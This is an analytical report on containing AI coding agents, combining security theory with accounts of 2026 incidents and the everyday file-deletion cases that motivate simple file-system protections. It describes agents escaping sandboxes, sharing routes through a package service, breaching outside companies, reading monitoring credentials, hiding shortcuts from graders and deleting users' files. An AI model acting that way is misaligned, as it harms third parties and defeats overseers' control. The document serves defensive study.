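The problem persists in modern processors. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains that a program's memory accesses change what the processor keeps in its caches, which changes how long another program takes to run. His research group tested x86 and Arm processors and found that they had no instructions for clearing many of their internal stores, so some timing channels were impossible to close. The group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an experimental processor that has the missing instructions. This limit is therefore partly due to current hardware, and better hardware could remove it.

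Covert channels are probably a minor concern for the developer. They require a receiver that can observe the same machine, and an agent with an approved network destination has much easier ways to send out her keys. Covert channels matter more on servers where several customers share a processor.

### Why a monitor can't enforce secrecy exactly

Even if designers found every channel, a sandbox would still have trouble telling harmless use of a channel from a leak. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzes what a run-time monitor can enforce, where a monitor is any mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. This definition includes firewalls and most operating system protections, so it also covers the kernel checks and proxies in agent sandboxes.

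A monitor has limited information. It sees the run in progress, but it doesn't see how that run will continue or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Let p(r) mean that run r is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets these conditions:

- The program satisfies the policy exactly when p(r) is true of every run r that it can produce, so that each run passes or fails on its own.
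- If p is false of an unfinished run, it is false of every longer run that begins the same way. Otherwise the monitor might let a bad start pass in the hope of a good ending, and the program might stop before reaching it.
- If p is false of a run, it is already false of some finite beginning of that run, so the monitor has a moment at which to act.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some bad thing never happens. "Never write outside the project folder" is one, because any run that breaks it does so at a particular step, and the monitor can refuse that step.

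Secrecy fails the first condition because whether a request leaks information depends on what the agent would have done in another run, and the monitor has no record of that run. Suppose the agent reads the developer's key and then requests package A from the package registry. This run looks normal, but if the agent would have requested package B had the key begun with a different digit, anyone watching the registry's traffic learns something about the key. No monitor can therefore enforce exactly the policy that secrets must not influence what leaves the machine.

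A monitor that can't enforce a policy exactly can still enforce a stricter one that rules out the leak along with a good deal of harmless activity. Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything, and the first file read moves it to a second state that allows everything except sending. This works if the monitor recognizes every way of reading and sending, and Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

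The laptop agent can't work under that rule if it relies on a remote model. The developer would have to exempt the model's service, and each exemption reopens a path for information. Keeping the keys out of the sandbox, as least privilege recommends, is a more practical way to tighten the policy, because then nobody has to judge the agent's messages.

Besides complete mediation, Schneider's result assumes that the program can't change the monitor and that the monitor can stop the program. Monitors can't control some events, such as the passage of time, so they can't guarantee that a user never waits more than ten seconds for a file. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, accounts for this by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider,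 corrects other problems in Schneider's account and better describes what monitors can enforce.

### Whether containment requires prediction

A mathematical proof seems to support the strong conclusion directly. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) consider a machine far more intelligent than any human. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that correctly determines, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans.

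The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that first runs T on I and then performs a harmful operation. The new program harms humans if and only if T stops on I. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

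The proof is valid, but it concerns a procedure that never errs on any program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that engineers care about particular programs. Engineers can establish facts about one program even though no method works for all programs, just as Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. CSER answers that the machine's builders could design it not to run arbitrary subroutines.

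That answer doesn't help much with a coding agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. Schneider's monitor is a better answer because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Suppose the program from the proof runs under a monitor that blocks the harmful operation whenever a program requests it. If T never stops, the program never reaches the harmful operation, and if T does stop, the program requests the operation and the monitor blocks it. The proof itself relies on this sort of isolation at one point, where it assumes that running T harms nobody because a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world".

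The monitor can prevent harm only when the harm takes the form of an operation it can recognize. It can recognize a write outside the project folder, but an upload to an approved server may be harmless or disastrous depending on its contents and purpose. To allow only the harmless uploads, someone or something has to judge them, and the proof rules out a judge that is right about every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case the judge will have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which still allows for very useful protection. Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of a set of dangerous actions, but computability theory doesn't explain an error rate that large.

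### A kernel with a proof

The claim that the software enforcing a sandbox contains unknown flaws is easy to believe of ordinary operating systems. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that these systems have tens of millions of lines of code and cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if code has improved since engineers formed that rule, he expects thousands of faults. He also counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux in a public list of vulnerabilities.

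The best counterexample is seL4, a microkernel from his own field. A microkernel leaves most of an operating system's functions to ordinary programs, and seL4 has only about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Its developers have written proofs that a computer can check. According to the seL4 project, these show for certain configurations that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification describes, and that the machine code does what the source code does. Further proofs show that one program cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its information without authorization. Since the developers completed the proof of functional correctness in 2009, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at a 2021 conference to take over a drone running seL4, and none succeeded.

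So enforcing software does not have to contain flaws, but any proof of this rests on assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* sets out those behind seL4's proofs in unusual detail. The proofs assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of assembly code in the Arm version are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of startup code have put the kernel into a proper initial state. They also assume that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The secrecy proof excludes timing channels. These assumptions matter because the project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Heiser adds that the proofs so far cover only a single processor core, while a modern laptop has several.

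Engineers can't simply extend the method to everything else the developer uses. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, though splitting a system into modules can reduce it. Taken literally, the rule means a specification a thousand times larger would take a million times the work.

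seL4 also has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own. To run her test suite on it, the developer would probably put Linux in a virtual machine. seL4 could keep that machine away from her other data, but she would still have to decide which folders and servers the agent could reach from inside it. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel doesn't guarantee a system that enforces isolation. There is a gap in the documentation too. Sison writes that the proofs don't yet establish quite what a developer would expect from reading the kernel's manual.

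Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, while an allowlist proxy it built itself failed. It concludes that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". If that holds generally, the third step of the argument applies more to new code and local settings, where flaws are more likely to remain, than to well-tested kernels. But every deployment has local settings, and the agent needs only one flaw to escape.

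### More able searchers

A flaw matters only if something finds it. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had judged too dangerous to release in April, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real open-source programs. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic described the work. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that a generally available model was comparable at this work. It also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user.

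But defenders can use the same models. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, writes that the project had already added AI reviews to its human ones and was receiving many good reports that outside researchers had prepared with AI. The headline finding of the project's first Mythos analysis was a single vulnerability. If maintainers find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, better models could make boundaries stronger.

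This serious objection limits the argument's conclusion to a *fixed* boundary. The curl example can't settle how often defenders will win, because curl's maintainer says it would be very hard to find a project that does more for security. A patch also protects only those who install it, and no maintainer will check the developer's own settings for mistakes.

Most of the time, an agent fixing a test is presumably not looking for flaws in its sandbox. But according to Anthropic, more capable models, though they make fewer mistakes, are also better at reaching a goal by a route that nobody anticipated or prohibited. An agent can overreach just by continuing to try after a refusal, and some agents have done this in real boundary failures.

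### What repetition adds

Repeated attempts would be a concern even if agents never improved. If each run has the same probability p of escaping the sandbox, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000. A developer who starts 50 runs a day would take about five and a half years to reach 100,000 runs. A company with 2,000 such developers would reach that number in a day, with a 63% chance of at least one escape. After three days, the chance would be 95%.

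The formula assumes that runs are independent, but real runs aren't. If the same software protects every laptop, any hole in it is present on all of them. A million runs are as safe as one if the software has no hole, but an agent that finds a hole may find it again the next day. The illustration shows only that a failure rate may look negligible for one run and still be unacceptable for a fleet.

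Adding a second layer, a common response to this problem, helps much less if one cause can defeat both layers. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 0.01% of the time. If there is also a 0.5% chance of a shared cause that defeats both, the probability of a joint failure rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as high. A third layer would hardly help if the same cause defeated it too. For example, a single flaw in the host's kernel can defeat both a process sandbox and the container it runs in.

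Measurements of prompt injection can be roughly compared with the formula. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. One hundred independent attempts at 0.1% each would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success.

This gap is too small to show that repetition helps attackers less than the formula predicts. Anthropic rounds the single-attempt rate. The formula predicts 4.9% after 100 attempts if the true rate is 0.05%, and 5.8% if it is 0.06%, so rounding alone could account for the gap.

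An older model provides better evidence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100, and the gap at 100 is too large to be due to rounding. A plausible explanation is that some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In a benchmark where attacks succeed on 1% of attempts in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest, a single attempt would succeed 0.1% of the time overall, and 100 attempts would succeed about 6% of the time. After 1,000 attempts the rate would level off near 10%, compared with 63% if attempts were independent. If real attacks behave like this, the share of vulnerable cases limits how often repeated attempts can succeed.

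The gap still doesn't show that adapting gives attackers no advantage. Adaptation raises the success rate and differences between scenarios lower it, so a single total can't separate the two effects. The benchmark also measures an outside attacker's adaptive attacks on a model, not a model's escape from a sandbox. The figures support the claim that persistence helps, but they don't measure how often an agent would get past a kernel.

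Newer models aren't necessarily easier to trick. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 4.7 was given a different test, so its result isn't directly comparable. The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. An agent can therefore become harder for attackers to control and also better at finding ways around restrictions, and the risk at the sandbox boundary depends on both.

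### The weak and the strong conclusion

The argument supports the weak conclusion that containment is limited. An agent needs channels to the outside, people rarely know everything it can reach through them, and even a verified kernel's security depends on assumptions about hardware and configuration. Anyone who trusts a boundary should therefore be able to state the conditions that trust depends on. Checking those conditions becomes more important as agents become more capable and more numerous.

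The strong conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent may never find the unknown flaws, and one that it does find may not lead to anything valuable. Some guarantees are also much easier to enforce than others. A monitor can keep an agent from writing outside a folder, even though no monitor can enforce perfect secrecy while allowing every harmless message. Lampson's paper is one of the main sources for the pessimistic view, but he argued that a trustworthy supervisor was possible.

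Time doesn't make failure certain either, unless the boundary stays as it is. If a boundary has a constant 10% chance of failing each year, the chance that it eventually fails approaches 100%. If maintenance instead halves that yearly chance every year, the chance that it ever fails stays below 20%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows whether defenders can reduce the risk that fast against improving agents. The strong conclusion requires showing that they can't. The five steps don't show this, because the fourth is only that the search improves and doesn't specify how quickly the boundary does.

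## What happened when capable agents met real boundaries

The first substantial evidence on whether agents find holes faster than people close them came in 2026. Several AI companies and one government institute disclosed that agents under test had acted on outsiders' computers, and the press tended to call all of these cases escapes. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds two different failures. OpenAI's agents got past a boundary, whereas the boundary the testers relied on in the Anthropic and Google tests did not exist. In a further case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given its agents network access.

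These differences affect what each case can prove. Only an agent that met a working boundary provides evidence of how well boundaries hold.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents needed software packages, so the containers could reach an internal service that fetched them. OpenAI hosted this service itself, using a commercial product called Artifactory. The assumed boundary therefore included the package service as well as the container and its network controls.

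Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, or 22% of the set, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent that keeps working on a task it can't solve has plenty of time to explore its environment.

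The trouble began in training runs unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it couldn't open without the internet. It tried to reach them through the package service and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note in the service asking others to upload a file it lacked. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board connecting runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The agents didn't need to exploit a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the service. This kind of sharing goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, and Lampson would have called the notes a storage channel.

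By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the message board and the forbidden connections. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary. About a week later, the agents' activity crashed the service, and the people repairing it discovered that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again early the next day.

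On July 9, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting to the internet, but it then found a way through the package service. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed, and used these along with flaws in the company's own systems. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. About 700 agents were involved, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

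Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after a separate alert led it to investigate.

That alert concerned an attack on OpenAI itself. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take control of a machine hosting their test environment, then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Agents with that access may be able to interfere with the monitoring meant to catch them.

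Of the four sources of harm, this was mainly overreach, since OpenAI found that the agents were looking for answers to their assigned tasks. Some also tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, though OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A grader that would mark a shortcut as a failure gives an agent a reason to hide it, even if the agent has no goal of its own.

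Training had probably made matters worse. OpenAI had trained persistence into the research model that drove most of the attack. During one training run, the model increasingly probed its environment for routes OpenAI had not intended it to use, and sometimes earned a reward for doing so.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs and blocked all outgoing network access from the research environment. It then removed the package service from that environment and required every run there to use a microVM. The company had already known about this stronger design but had evidently not used it for all of its research runs. The Stack reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for microVMs over containers in a public talk on July 1.

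The longer-term redesign adds a second, independent layer of network controls, so that a flaw in one layer isn't enough to allow an escape. It also prevents a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an "offline world" for its most advanced models, a stored copy of parts of the web where they can practise browsing without connecting to the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that some connections to outside networks remain because staff need them to run and monitor the experiments.

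A model got out of this offline environment on September 20. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool had returned nothing useful. It found a misconfigured network service and used it to question a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Diario TI reports that the run did not stop automatically as planned, and that someone ended it manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days.

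Before resuming on October 1, the company assigned teams of agents, running on the models it considered best at hacking, to attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave them the source code and configuration details. The agents found previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way to pass messages between agents through the processor's hardware, a kind of covert channel Lampson described in 1973.

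In ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the teams found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect, and the October post has a heading about "novel paths to the internet". Still, an attacker who needs luck and must avoid detection is in a worse position than the July agents, who used the package service for days without anyone stopping them.

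OpenAI's new monitoring seems to be a large improvement, though the best evidence for it comes from a replay. When OpenAI ran the recorded July activity through the new system, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI designed the system with this incident in mind, so it should do well on this test. The replay also can't show how people would have responded to the alert. In June, they received an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rules, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since also built a control that can halt a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

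Isolation can also interfere with monitoring. When Anthropic ran its desktop agent Claude Cowork in a virtual machine to contain it, customers' security software couldn't reach inside. Administrators could export logs afterwards, but they couldn't watch the agent live with their usual tools.

In August, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures to secure the research environments. The measures also haven't stopped models from trying to get around them. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a further disclosure about an internal model that looked for another way to the internet after its approved connection failed.

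### Tests with no wall to break

In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed that models had reached real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Google and Meta tied their cases to Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for their developers. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) names Irregular in Anthropic's case as well. In each case, the test environment had an internet connection it was not supposed to have.

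Anthropic announced three incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation sessions. According to Raftari, the models had been told they were working in an offline simulation, but the connection was live. One fictional target had the same name as a real organization. The models treated the real computers they encountered as part of the exercise, and one published a malicious package in a public software registry, where people outside the test could download it. Anthropic later blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. In one case, however, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped.

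Three incidents in 141,006 sessions is about one per 47,000. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance, because the total doesn't show how many sessions had a live connection or a task that called for an attack. The count was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It occurred in sessions that the first review had left out. Raftari concludes that an audit is only as credible as its coverage, and the same is true of any rate calculated from one.

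Google's model Gemini accessed the systems of three organizations in May. In one case it guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public. Google said Gemini had believed the sites were within the scope of its test and that it stopped in all three cases. It stopped only after gaining access, so stopping limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusions. Google did not announce the cases at first because it judged they had done no harm. No public technical report exists, so Raftari treats his account of the causes as provisional.

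Meta confirmed its case in August. Tom's Guide reported that one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta attributed the connection to a mistake by Irregular and said there was no sandbox escape.

Meta's description is correct, and it applies to the other cases too. The agents didn't have to overcome any network boundary, so their success doesn't show how strong a properly closed sandbox would have been. The testers' threat model wrongly assumed that the environment was offline, and all their conclusions about its safety depended on that assumption. Trying to reach an outside address before each run would probably have exposed the mistake. Raftari recommends such checks both before a run and while the agent is working, since a configuration can change.

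In these cases, the models were bad at telling practice targets from real companies, and a network connection doesn't carry a label that distinguishes them. Where the difference matters, something outside the model has to enforce the list of permitted targets.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access to equip them as a real attacker would be, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a few runs, the agents attacked real systems and persistently targeted real people, though their task did not call for it. Cross's *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026) puts the number at 10 of 122.

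That is about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. This is far higher than Anthropic's one incident per 47,000 sessions, but the two figures measure different things. The institute counted runs of a hacking test in which agents had an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted all the sessions in its review. The institute's figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to give a capable agent an open connection during such a test.

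The sandbox policy allowed connections to the whole internet, and only the instructions limited what the agents were supposed to do there, so no sandbox mechanism broke. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It could resume most of its work by October 1.

In a later case, some agents got around a boundary that testers added partway through an experiment. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the organization behind the benchmark, and sent 36,411 requests to a test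 address there in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognized the substitution and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. The account is second-hand, but it resembles what happened at OpenAI, where the search for a workaround also followed an impossible task.

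### How typical these cases are

The testers at OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that customers normally have, to measure the models' full abilities. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. It reports that in preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with two safeguards: its standing instructions and the production harness, the program that surrounds the model in OpenAI's products.

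The result is good news for the developer with the failing test, whose agent comes with such a harness. But the figure comes from the company itself and gives only a relative reduction. If an unprotected model attacked infrastructure in one run out of ten, a 100-fold reduction would still leave attacks in one run out of a thousand. The harness also changes only the agent's tendencies, so the boundary is no stronger if the agent does try to cross it.

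Agents also looked for ways around their boundaries outside hacking tests. The agent with the spreadsheet and the agent looking for a blog's author were doing ordinary office tasks, and each tried another route when its tools didn't work. Coding agents run into missing files and broken connections every day. The spreadsheet and blog cases show that an operator can't rule out this behavior by avoiding dangerous subjects. They don't show how often it happens in products, because both agents were in training, without the full set of production safeguards.

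Nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from the public record, because it is biased in both directions. Organizations have more reason to report an agent that broke into another company than one that was blocked and gave up, so the published cases probably make boundaries look weaker than they are. Failures that go unnoticed or unreported have the opposite effect. Anthropic overlooked one for months, and Google kept quiet about three. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected their systems or websites, according to Tom's Guide.

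In one of the few published accounts of what worked, Anthropic reported that its hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp held up but its own proxy did not. This seems to conflict with the virtual machine escapes that OpenAI's attack teams found. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's tests put more pressure on the sandbox. Anthropic was describing normal use of its products and the flaws people had reported in them, while OpenAI had its strongest models work only on escaping, which can defeat mechanisms that are otherwise dependable.

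### Bad engineering or an inherent limit

Outside experts blamed OpenAI's engineering. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the incident resulted from the company "being maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told the outlet that the right environment for such a test is "completely air-gapped away from the internet".

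Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that letting the agents use a package proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He said they should have sent their requests to a person or another agent outside the environment, who would then have placed the packages in a read-only location. This would have removed both the agents' path through the service and their message board. Keirstead also suspected that nobody had been monitoring the environment. According to OpenAI's later report, its monitoring did raise an alert in June, but its staff let the run continue.

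Much of the later report supports these critics. OpenAI gave separate runs the same credentials, resumed its tests two days after discovering a serious compromise, and left a publicly known kernel flaw open on at least one machine. Exploiting these mistakes did not require a brilliant opponent, and security engineers have warned against all of them for decades. The tests involving Irregular support the critics even more clearly, because the boundary in those tests was missing.

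Other observers think that better maintenance would not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an experiment by the security firm Trail of Bits in which a model specialized in hacking escaped a virtual machine often enough to convince the tester that it could. He concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain such an agent because "there is simply too much attack surface". Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that leading models can also find and exploit weaknesses that researchers deliberately left in containers.

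Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sees a broader problem of control, saying in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". That did happen, but it is weak evidence of an inherent limit because the attack on that infrastructure began with a flaw that already had a public exploit.

The better evidence comes from the package service, where agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the manufacturer had known about. When OpenAI closed the routes it had discovered, agents found others within days. They also shared what they learned, so a discovery in one run helped agents in later ones. A sandbox designer who planned for one short run by one program would have underestimated these agents even without the careless mistakes. Similarly, OpenAI's attack teams escaped virtual machines that the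 company had already hardened.

The two readings are compatible because they apply to different parts of the July incident. The agents' repeated success against the service suggests that ordinary engineering (installing a respected product, fixing known flaws and reviewing alerts when convenient) isn't enough against agents this capable running in large numbers without safeguards. But the worst damage followed weeks of warnings, and a stricter operator could have stopped the runs in May or June, so the case doesn't show that careful engineering would also have failed.

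OpenAI's rebuilt environment is a better test of that, and its results so far are mixed. One model escaped through a configuration error when the company had strong reason to be careful. The attack teams then broke individual layers but, by OpenAI's account, found no easy and quiet way through all of them. Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

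## The case for simple file-system protections

The case for simple protections starts with ordinary worries, such as the fear of the developer with the failing test that her agent will delete the wrong folder. OpenAI rebuilt its test environment for a different problem, agents that may spend days looking for a way out. Supporters of simple protections argue that most harm from everyday agents comes from a mistake or from an instruction that an attacker has slipped in. This harm happens through ordinary operations, like deleting a file or contacting a server, which a short policy can block. People also leave a protection on if it is easy to use. A few simple rules should therefore provide most of the value of a separate environment with much less effort.

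### What goes wrong in everyday use

In December 2025, Claude Code ran a delete command on a user's Mac. The command listed three folders and ended with a tilde, the shorthand for the user's home directory, so it deleted most of the user's files. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, given after it read the log.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the model had tried to change HOME, a setting that tells programs where the home directory is, to create a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a similar case, in which the investor Matt Shumer reported losing most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up task.

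Nick Davidov, who runs a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the agent deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photos.

None of these cases involved an attacker, and an ordinary delete command was enough to do the damage. A few anecdotes can't establish what most harm looks like, but two larger collections suggest a similar pattern.

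*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a working attack, agents overwrote files in 44%, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 130 of the 290 reports, the model took an action the user had not intended, and in 21 it followed an attacker's instruction.

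*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports about agents of all kinds. Of 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, 62 involved no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 incidents. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections. Reading mainly security research therefore gives a misleading picture of what has gone wrong in practice so far. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of 487 events, keeps realized harm separate from demonstrated attacks for this reason.

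Some of the 62 incidents without an attacker were more than simple mistakes. Wang and colleagues attribute 23 of the 72 incidents to an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder or database. But they attribute another 21 to powerful actions that nobody had to confirm, and 10 to agents that went beyond their task.

These are counts of reports, and nobody appears to have measured how often such harm occurs in everyday use. That would require knowing how many sessions went well and how many losses went unreported. Leaks are probably undercounted, because a user notices an empty home directory at once but may never learn that someone has copied a key. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, victims who remained unaware had typically had credentials stolen, and security researchers had to report those cases.

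Benchmarks have a known number of runs, but their tasks are artificial. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four agent products the same harmless request to tidy up, and three of them deleted an old settings file they should have left alone. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions on this benchmark rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Users rarely write such a statement, so the higher figure is probably closer to normal use, but neither figure was measured on real projects.

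### jai on the developer's laptop

A Stanford computer science professor wrote jai by hand. According to jai's FAQ, he had earlier tried to have an AI write a container, and he had to restart his machine repeatedly because of the results.

To use jai, the developer opens a terminal in her project folder and types "jai claude" instead of "claude". If she does this in her home directory, jai by default refuses to start, because it would be giving the agent everything she owns. Otherwise it starts the agent with its own view of the file system:

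- The project folder is the real one, and the agent can read, change or delete anything in it.
- The agent can see the files in her home directory, but any changes it makes there go to a separate layer.
- The folders for temporary files are private to the jail, which is jai's name for the agent's environment.
- The agent can't change files anywhere else on the disk.

The separate layer uses copy-on-write, which Linux provides through a file system called overlayfs. Overlayfs places a writable upper layer over a lower layer that it leaves unchanged. When the agent opens a file, overlayfs uses the version in the upper layer if there is one and otherwise the original. The first time the agent changes a file, overlayfs copies it to the upper layer and applies the change to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, overlayfs puts a marker in the upper layer that hides the original from the agent.

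Suppose the agent now installs the missing package. The package manager unpacks it into the real project folder and saves a few settings in the home directory, but those settings go to the upper layer. If the package's installation script adds a line to the developer's shell startup file, that change also goes to the upper layer, so the next terminal she opens outside the jail reads the original file. She can keep a change by shutting down the jail and copying the file out. If she does nothing, the layer remains, and a later agent in the same jail will see the altered startup file.

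The delete command from December 2025 would still have emptied the project folder under jai, but the rest of the home directory would have survived. However, that user and Shumer both had Macs, and jai runs only on Linux. A process sandbox that allows writes only in the project folder would have given them similar protection.

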